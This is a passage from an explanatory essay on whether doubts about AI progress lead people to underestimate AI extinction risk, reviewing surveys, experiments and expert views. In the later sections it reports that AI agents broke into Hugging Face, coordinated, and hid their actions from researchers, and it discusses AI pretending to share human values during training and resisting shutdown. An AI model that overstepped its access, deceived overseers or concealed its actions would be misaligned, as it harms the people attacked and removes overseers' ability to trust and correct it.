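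People who read that AI would take jobs within a few years were generally no more worried than people who read that it would happen decades later, and no more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a prediction, they found somewhat more concern about technological unemployment than in the group that had read none, but no more support for the policies.

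Oddly, 2060 was the only date that by itself significantly increased worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more believable than an imminent upheaval. The difference may also be due to chance, since a significant result for one date and not for the others doesn't show that the dates had different effects.

With about 610 people in each group, the experiment would usually have detected a small difference, around 0.16 standard deviations, between groups given different dates. So it is good evidence that reading one short text with an early date doesn't make Americans much more worried about jobs. It is weaker evidence against the claim that underestimating AI progress causes people to underestimate AI risk, for two reasons.

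The first is that Menon and Zhang asked about jobs rather than extinction. Many people have lived through a factory closure or a change of career, and already have opinions about how hard it is to find new work. They may have thought little about whether AI could kill everyone, so news about AI progress might change their estimate of that risk more. It might also change it less, because capable AI leads much more directly to job losses than to extinction.

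The second is that reading the texts did not meaningfully change participants' views about when job losses would happen. Menon and Zhang therefore mainly showed that it is hard to change people's timelines with a prediction. They learned much less about what would happen if those timelines changed. Those who doubted the earliest prediction also had good reason, since machines have not replaced most teachers or nurses and less than three months of 2026 are left.

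Zhang found much the same thing before chatbots became popular. In three experiments summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. Political scientists still focus mostly on the economy. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why AI hasn't become a strongly polarising political issue, and their experiment was about its economic effects.

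### The missing experiment

No well-known experiment tests whether changing what members of the public believe about AI's capability changes their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, though a lesser-known one may exist. The nearest substitute is the small reading test that Field gave to experts.

A useful version would need to check that people believed the news. Researchers could show half the participants a recent AI system doing something they had said AI couldn't do, then ask everyone when they expected human-level AI and how likely they thought extinction was by 2100. If the demonstration changed people's timelines but not their estimates of extinction risk, that would be strong evidence against the idea that underestimating AI progress causes people to underestimate the risk.

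It would also need to be large. Suppose the demonstration raised people's expectations of AI by 0.2 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of expectation raised perceived risk by 0.21, as in the German study if the whole correlation were causal. The effect on perceived risk would be

0.2 × 0.21 ≈ 0.04 standard deviations

Researchers would need about 9,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect that small. Menon and Zhang's experiment was a good size for a survey experiment, but it could have missed the effect. If a demonstration changed people's expectations five times as much, researchers would need only about 360 people in each group, so they would do better to look for a more convincing demonstration than a bigger sample.

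### Hearing the case for danger

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the argument for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and then took audience questions. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely without interference.

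*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 54 of them, didn't change their answer at all. Of the rest, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Previous familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
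|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This result is not directly comparable to Menon and Zhang's finding of almost no effect, because the Harvard audience heard an argument that superhuman AI would be dangerous, not just news that it was near. Such an argument can change how dangerous people think superhuman AI would be without changing when they expect it. Nobody asked the audience about timelines or capability, so we can't tell whether those beliefs changed too.

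The increase is also less certain than it looks. The study had no comparison group that attended a different talk. People who had just spent an hour listening to Soares, who co-wrote the study, may have felt they were expected to give a higher number. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who left early were the least convinced, the results overstate the effect. People chose from seven ranges rather than giving exact numbers, so moving from "40–60%" to "60–80%" counted as 20 points even if someone's estimate had only risen from 58% to 62%.

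The audience was also unusual. Its members arrived with a median estimate of about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023, and 93% already agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

Newcomers and people who knew the subject well began the Harvard event with similar estimates. In Field's survey, by contrast, the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. By the end of the Harvard event, the newcomers gave higher estimates than those who already knew the arguments. This may be because the newcomers had heard a good argument for the first time, or because they had not yet heard the best replies to it. A survey some weeks later would have shown whether their new estimates lasted.

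### Messages that make people want to act

Campaigners have tested which warnings about AI are most likely to get people to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

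Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the existential risk messages did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced, and underestimate exponential growth. Only the last explanation is about underestimating AI. People who underestimate exponential growth could find a scenario of rapid progress such as *AI 2027* unrealistic.

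The test doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because it compared messages without measuring what people believed. Nor does it show that people thought extinction unlikely. A father might think there is a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone and still sign a petition about chatbots for children first, because he thinks that petition might achieve something. The test also only ranked messages against one another, so the theme that ranked last of six could still persuade many people if they saw it alone.

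Together, the Harvard event and the test suggest that a message can make people think AI is more dangerous without making them do anything about it. But nobody tested the same message for both effects, and the audiences were very different.

### Concern as AI improved

AI's scores on difficult benchmarks rose steeply during 2025. Yet in November of that year, Trippenbach and colleagues reported that public concern about AI had held steady, with around 60% of people in various polls concerned about losing control of it. Some polls showed growing concern about particular harms, such as job losses and deepfakes, while others showed less concern about harm or more optimism. The researchers found no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk. If underestimating AI were the main thing keeping people calm, concern should have risen as AI improved.

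One explanation is that most people didn't notice. Few people follow mathematics benchmarks, and public opinion of AI seems to change slowly. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) compares AIMS surveys from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Americans rated current AI's ability to think analytically at an average of 62.7 out of 100 in 2021 and 67.1 in 2023. They seem to have been less impressed by large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, than by AI in general, even though these models had impressed experts most. When another sample was asked the same question about large language models in 2023, the average was only 57.7.

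Another explanation is that people noticed but weren't surprised. Someone who said in the 2023 AIMS survey that superintelligence was five years away had no reason to become more alarmed when AI got better at mathematics in 2025. Growing familiarity could also have reassured some people while the pace of progress frightened others, leaving overall concern unchanged. Or the corrective reading may be wrong about most of the public, and people who learn that AI is more capable than they thought may not usually conclude that it is more dangerous.

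These explanations are hard to tell apart using polls that reach different people each time and word their questions differently. In 2023, for example, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction, in response to a question that set no deadline. When Rethink Priorities set a limit of 50 years and offered different answer options, only 22% called extinction at least moderately likely. A change in wording could easily produce a bigger apparent trend than three years of AI progress would.

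News of harm can attract attention without any advance in capability. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Americans and others rarely searched online for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides by young people who had confided in chatbots. Those reports contained nothing new about the chatbots' capabilities. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low even after the CAIS statement and an international summit on AI safety.

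The events of 2026 make it even harder to isolate the effect of progress. In July alone, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and senior figures at leading AI companies issued their warning. Someone who became more worried that summer might have been reacting to the harm, the warning, or what the agents were capable of. Even they might not know which, because the break-in both caused harm and demonstrated capability.

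Pollsters could separate these influences better by asking the same people every month what they think AI can do and how dangerous they think it is. In some months a powerful new model comes out and there is no serious incident, and in others there is an incident involving a model people already know. If concern rose only in the second kind of month, AI progress probably wouldn't be the cause.

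## Other reasons for a low risk estimate

Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, as saying in March 2026, "I think we've achieved AGI." In September, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he gave a 0% chance that the world would end in 2030 and called it irresponsible to scare people. Anyone who holds both views must be calm about AI for some reason other than thinking AGI will never arrive.

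### Four combinations of belief

In the table below, "soon" means within about ten years. A high estimate means a risk of roughly 10% or more. If the person gives no number, it means they treat loss of control over AI as a serious danger.

| | High risk estimate | Low risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expects human-level AI soon | Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei | Jensen Huang |
| Does not expect it soon | Stuart Russell in 2016 | Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun |

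Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on machine learning, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though nobody knew how to estimate it (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, 2026). He thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1% (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*). He used to think such a catastrophe might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks ten or fewer (凤凰网, *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听*, 2026, in Chinese). He estimates the risk over the coming decades at 10% to 20%, so by his figures, at least half of that risk falls within the next ten years.

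Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower AI progress. Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’* quotes him as writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought that, if unchecked, this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

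Huang and Hinton disagree less about 2030 than the headlines suggest. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, even the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.02%, which most people would round to zero. But according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Huang also rejects Hinton's longer-range figure as "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting a specific outcome, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The bus comparison is a good reason to act on a 10% risk, but it gives Huang no reason to accept the 10% estimate.

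Huang is a less clear example of a calm believer in AI than he first appears. The podcast host had defined AGI as AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang pointed out that the host hadn't said the company must last, and he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he has since declared a second time that AGI is here. He may believe that AGI exists in this limited sense and still doubt that AI will become far more capable than people. The Cybernews survey is better evidence that calm believers exist, since some of its respondents apparently thought AGI was close or already here and still gave catastrophe less than a 10% chance.

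Russell is the opposite case because he gave a distant date in Etzioni's poll while already warning about superintelligence. His views on timing may have changed since.

Ng and LeCun fit the claim that doubters are calm, but each also has a reason for calm that doesn't depend on timing. Ng expects AGI to take decades, and he also rejects the story of AI as a separate species that takes over. Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* lists LeCun among the researchers who doubt that today's neural networks are evidence that uncontrollable superintelligence is imminent. He also trusts engineers. In a post that Yampolskiy quotes, he says people would have to be extremely talented to build a robot that destroys everything in its path to fetch a cup of coffee, and extremely stupid not to include obvious safeguards. LeCun could still make this argument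 if language models reached human level next year, even though he would have been wrong about them.

Some people expect human-level AI soon and are calm about it, while others expect it to take a long time and still worry. Doubt about AI progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a low risk estimate. It could still be a common cause of low estimates, just as smoking causes most lung cancer even though most smokers never get it and some people who have never smoked do. The views of a few famous people can't show how often doubt leads to low estimates, or whether it does at all.

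### Objections that do not depend on slow progress

Yampolskiy sorts 35 objections to worrying about AI into six categories: priorities, technical matters, safety research, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Some of them are compatible with a very high risk estimate. One is that humanity should make way for smarter beings, and a person who believes this could think extinction likely and welcome it. Another is that nobody can ever make AI safe, so safety research is a waste of effort. People who refuse to support work on AI risk may therefore be more pessimistic than the people asking for their support.

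For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) held long interviews with 22 people in the effective altruism movement who either thought AGI could not plausibly cause extinction, leaving aside deliberate misuse, or thought the movement overrated AI safety. About 90% had spent at least ten hours reading, thinking or talking about the subject. He didn't count how many people gave each argument, so the interviews show the range of reasons for scepticism but not which were most common.

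Some interviewees doubted that AI would progress quickly. A translator had heard for decades that machines were about to take over the profession, and was still correcting their mistakes. Another interviewee was fairly sure that AGI was more than 50 years away, but would want a lot of effort to go into safety if convinced that it was 20 years away. This person fits the corrective reading well. Others gave reasons for a low risk estimate that would still apply if they expected AGI sooner.

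**Control is easy.** One interviewee pointed out that a program that only recognises handwritten numbers will never take over the world, and concluded that developers can stay safe by limiting what a system takes in and what it can do. This is true of the number reader, but companies are trying to build systems that can do almost anything. Another argued that a machine would never learn to avoid being switched off, because its trainers could leave out the runs in which someone switched it off instead of scoring them as failures. That might work for a program that learns one game from scratch, but a model trained on a large share of human writing has many other ways to learn what an off-switch does.

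Several interviewees expected humans to check every plan an AI system produced before anyone carried it out. One couldn't see why anybody would let the same system make a plan and carry it out. Companies now sell agents that do both. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton says that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, which were supposed to exploit a software flaw, worked out how to cooperate and conspired to hide what they had done from researchers. The interviewees' guess about how people would use AI was reasonable, but it was wrong for some systems.

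**AI will have decent goals.** Some interviewees expected AI to pick up human morality from its training data. Grace makes a more careful version of this argument. People's values differ even after a lot of reflection, and most of us don't consider it a catastrophe if someone with slightly different values has power. An AI system's values therefore only have to be close enough to ours, and nobody knows how close that is.

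Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, because a future that lacked just one of them, such as our dislike of boredom, might be worthless to us. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose looks terrible. Yet a program that has learned to draw faces from thousands of photographs almost never leaves out the nose. If AI learns our values as well as it has learned our faces, the remaining errors may be small.

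Grace sees two ways an AI's values might differ greatly from ours. The training examples might be too few, which more data would help to fix. Or training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to share our values until it is free to act on its own. In that case its real values could be almost anything, and good behaviour during training would be little evidence of what they were. Grace adds that society already keeps many people with bad values in line by making it against their interests to misbehave. This probably works less well on more capable beings, so her argument is most reassuring about AI that isn't far above human level.

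**Killing everyone is hard.** One interviewee thought that intelligence gives less power than people assume. Humans have not become more intelligent in the last 10,000 years, but they have become far more powerful by organising in large groups. A single machine, however clever, would face all of them. Another interviewee compared the world to the weather, which nobody can predict very far ahead, and doubted that any system could steer something so complicated towards human extinction.

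The point about organisation is a good one, but it is reassuring only if AI systems work alone, and hundreds of agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. If humans are powerful because they cooperate, a large group of cooperating machines should worry us more than a single, highly intelligent one. The machines would still need power stations and factories, as Richards and colleagues argue, and several interviewees expected shortages of electricity, chips and money to give people time to react.

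**Society will respond.** Interviewees expected any powerful system to work under close scrutiny, and expected governments and companies with far more resources to resist it if they suspected a plan. Yampolskiy answers that laws against hacking, viruses and even spam have worked badly. Partial success is still good enough for most dangers, but Hinton told the Guardian that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance." The argument from society's response is therefore strongest if the first serious failures are small.

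**Civilisation may collapse before AGI is built.** A few interviewees doubted that civilisation would remain stable long enough to build AGI. This pessimism lowers the estimate of AI risk, but not by much unless it is extreme. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 10%, and who gives civilisation a 30% chance of collapsing before AGI arrives, should still put it at 7%.

### Long arguments

Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objects that doomsday scenarios involve a long series of steps, and that if any one of them fails, there is no doomsday. If a catastrophe requires *n* steps, its probability is

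P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each *p* is the probability of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened. With seven steps at 50% each, the result is about 0.8%. With seven steps at 90% each, it is 48%. The number of steps matters less than how probable each one is once the others are in place, and people can easily set these figures too low. Whether AI would resist correction may look like a coin toss in general, but it is a different question about a system that is already highly capable and already pursuing a goal we dislike.

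The formula also describes only one route to disaster. If there were ten independent routes, each with only a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Hinton mentions engineered viruses, cyberattacks and chaos spread by talking to people as ways AI could harm us, and says there are countless others. A sceptic can reply that these routes aren't independent, because most of them require an AI system that wants to harm us or doesn't mind doing so. If so, adding more routes raises the total risk much less than if they were independent.

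One of Trötzmüller's interviewees listed what they would have to believe before taking the threat seriously: that there is a point after which nobody can prevent our destruction, that we can't detect it until we have passed it, that we haven't passed it yet, that acting now would reduce the danger, and that we can work out how to act. They rejected the whole list because they doubted some of it. But the last two items are about whether it is worth trying to help, and the risk could be high even if nothing we do can reduce it.

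Distrust of long arguments is still sensible, but people who set aside the argument for danger differ in what they believe without it. Interviewees thought of earlier predictions of disaster, which had been wrong. Hinton thinks of how humans have never before made anything that might soon be smarter than they are. These comparisons lead to opposite conclusions about the risk, though neither requires a long argument.

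### Doubts about capability under other names

Several of these objections depend on what AI can do, even though they don't mention progress. Whether people could switch off an AI system depends on whether it can copy itself, deceive its operators or persuade someone to protect it. "It has no body" assumes that the system is not very good at using the internet, and "people would notice" assumes that it is not very good at hiding. The earlier rough count, in which seven of Yampolskiy's objections depend on capability, is therefore a minimum.

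One interviewee made the testable prediction that AI will never learn to deceive real people, because it learns through millions of attempts and nobody can build a simulated world full of realistic people for it to practise on. If Hinton describes the Hugging Face agents correctly, AI has acquired at least some of that ability without such a world. The interviewee might now consider AI more dangerous, although better scores in mathematics would have given them no reason to. Others wanted stronger evidence. One would believe that a rogue AI could be as destructive as a nuclear arsenal only after seeing an AI destroy a city.

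### When the feeling comes before the belief

People may also doubt AI's capabilities because they fear the consequences. Turing described the "heads in the sand" objection as the hope and belief that machines cannot think, because it would be too dreadful if they could. He rightly considered the argument too insubstantial to need refuting. But as a description of people, it reverses the usual claim that doubts about capability lead them to underestimate the risk, since here fear of the consequences leads to the doubts.

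Unlike Huang or LeCun, people who find thinking machines too dreadful to believe in already accept that such machines would be dreadful. Their estimate of the risk if such machines were built is high, and only their disbelief keeps them calm. If a demonstration overcame that disbelief, they should become worried at once, and the corrective reading would be right about them.

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, suggests that pride may have a similar effect. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he says superintelligence could threaten people's sense of self-worth, because it is hard to feel capable when a computer may soon replace you. He adds that people who feel secure in their own worth are more open to unwelcome information. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of participants to write about something they are proud of before showing everyone the same evidence about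 AI. If pride makes people doubt such evidence, that half should find it more convincing.

People can also express doubt for political reasons. Yampolskiy, drawing on Baum's work, distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims at the truth, from politicised scepticism, which has other aims. He compares AI companies to tobacco companies, which spent years assuring the public that cigarettes were safe. Tobacco companies had a reason to deny that cigarettes were harmful, but not that people would enjoy them. Similarly, a company that sells AI gains when customers think the AI is powerful and loses when they think it is dangerous. Financial incentives should therefore push people towards Huang's combination of beliefs, in which AI is very capable and the risk is low, rather than towards doubt about progress.

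Nvidia was worth about $5.3 trillion when Huang gave his interview to CBS, and Hinton has suggested that the company has a commercial interest in rapid AI development, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning that AI could* (2026). Huang answers that Nvidia would lose value if the industry's products weren't safe. This is a fair point about faulty products, which cost the seller money fairly quickly, but a weaker one about a danger that might appear only after years of record sales.

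*‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang also suspects the motives of AI leaders who spread "doomsday narratives". He has suggested that they want attention or political influence, or hope that new rules will free them from existing laws. Some of Trötzmüller's interviewees had similar suspicions about AI safety researchers. One thought that researchers gained status by working on such an important problem and, after years of effort, didn't want to admit that it might be less serious. Another compared them to medical students, who often believe they have the disease they are studying. Several noticed that the arguments could be traced back to a few admired writers.

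These motives could lead worried people to overrate both AI and its dangers. But they can't explain all of the worry, because Turing and Good expressed it long before there was a movement that could give them status. Greed also doesn't easily explain the warning from Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned shortly before the company's planned stock market listing and said that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that many executives and senior researchers chose their words carefully in the media but expressed fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate how high they think the risk is. But a warning can be mistaken even if it is honest and costs the speaker money, and Huang could be right about extinction for reasons unrelated to his shares.

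### One cause for both beliefs

Some people may also doubt AI progress and worry little about AI risk because they expect the world to change slowly. Trötzmüller's interviewees cited failed predictions in the past as a reason both to expect AGI late and to doubt that AI would ever kill everyone. Someone who reasons this way bases both views on the same history, rather than inferring the low risk from the late date.

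This could produce the weak link that surveys find. Suppose that expecting slow change has a correlation of −0.5 with how likely people think major AI developments are, and of −0.4 with how risky they think AI is. If neither belief affects the other, and nothing else connects them, the correlation between them will be

(−0.5) × (−0.4) = 0.20

That is almost exactly the correlation in the German study. The two figures in the illustration are invented, but they show that a moderate common cause could explain the whole result.

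Distrust of abstract argument could also make people doubt both rapid AI progress and AI risk. A laboratory scientist who believes only what experiments show will not be persuaded by a graph that predicts human-level AI in 2030 or by a story about how that AI might escape. Such a person may not have a definite probability in mind until they have to give one in a survey.

Self-interest may also sometimes lead people to give low estimates of both AI progress and AI risk. Yampolskiy lists the objection that researchers should avoid publicly discussing AI's risks and future abilities, because doing so might bring regulation or, after disappointed hopes, another collapse in funding. An academic who feared this would play down both, at least in public. An expectation of slow change, by contrast, is often reasonable, and its influence on both estimates doesn't make either one wrong.

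### Calm that comes from confidence in AI

People can also consider the risk low because they think AI is very capable. In his interview with the Atlantic, Hinton imagined an AI agent with much the same task as Russell's climate-control system. A moderately intelligent agent might get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that we wanted less carbon dioxide so that people could live in a better world. More intelligence reduces the danger of this kind of mistake, so someone who expects AI to become extremely capable could reasonably worry less about it.

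Hinton remains worried because understanding what people want is different from caring about it. He thinks greater intelligence might make us safer if AI's main concern were our well-being, but that its main concern at present is achieving whatever goal it has. A system might take control from us simply because that was the easiest way to achieve its goal. How much people should be reassured by their confidence in AI's intelligence therefore depends on what they believe about its goals.

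Expecting benefits from AI can also make people worry less about its risks. People judge a technology's risks partly by whether they like it, a habit psychologists call the affect heuristic. Someone who likes a technology tends to rate its benefits high and its risks low, although a powerful technology can have both large benefits and large risks. The American findings on trust in AI and the German comparison of experts with the public both fit this pattern. Neither survey shows that trust or expected benefits made people worry less, since people may trust AI because they have good reason to think it is safe.

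Such trust can go too far. A hospital manager who has watched a program read scans correctly for a year has good evidence that it will read the next one correctly, but very little evidence about what a much more capable system would do if it had something to gain by deceiving her. But people who are calm about AI because of its benefits aren't always making this mistake. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees believed that technology had always solved more problems than it created. Someone who agrees might put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% and still want to build it, because they expect it to prevent even worse disasters. A researcher would have to ask them directly how large they think the risk is, because their enthusiasm shows only that they think it is worth taking.

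### An experiment to tell these explanations apart

The explanations predict similar survey results, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to change one belief and measure whether the other changes. They could separate some of the explanations by showing people a demonstration of impressive AI, an experiment that nobody seems to have run on the public. They could separate the rest by adding a group that sees good evidence that engineers can control an AI system. Participants would need to know about that system already, so that the evidence didn't also make AI look more capable.

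| Explanation | Effect of an impressive demonstration on the risk estimate | Effect of evidence about control on the capability belief |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about AI makes people calm | Rises | None |
| Dread makes people doubt AI | Rises if they accept the demonstration | Rises |
| Expecting slow change causes both beliefs | None | None |
| Confidence in AI makes people calm | Falls | None |

The result in the last column would be the most informative. Learning that engineers can control AI is no reason to think it will be more capable. If people still became more willing to believe in human-level AI once it seemed less frightening, fear must have been making them reluctant to believe in it, as Turing suspected.

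Researchers would also need to look at how each person's answer changed, because different explanations may apply to different people. The 22 forecasters, for example, disagreed about whether explosive economic growth from AI would make catastrophe more or less likely. If a demonstration divided the public in the same way, the average risk estimate might hardly change even if most people's estimates did.
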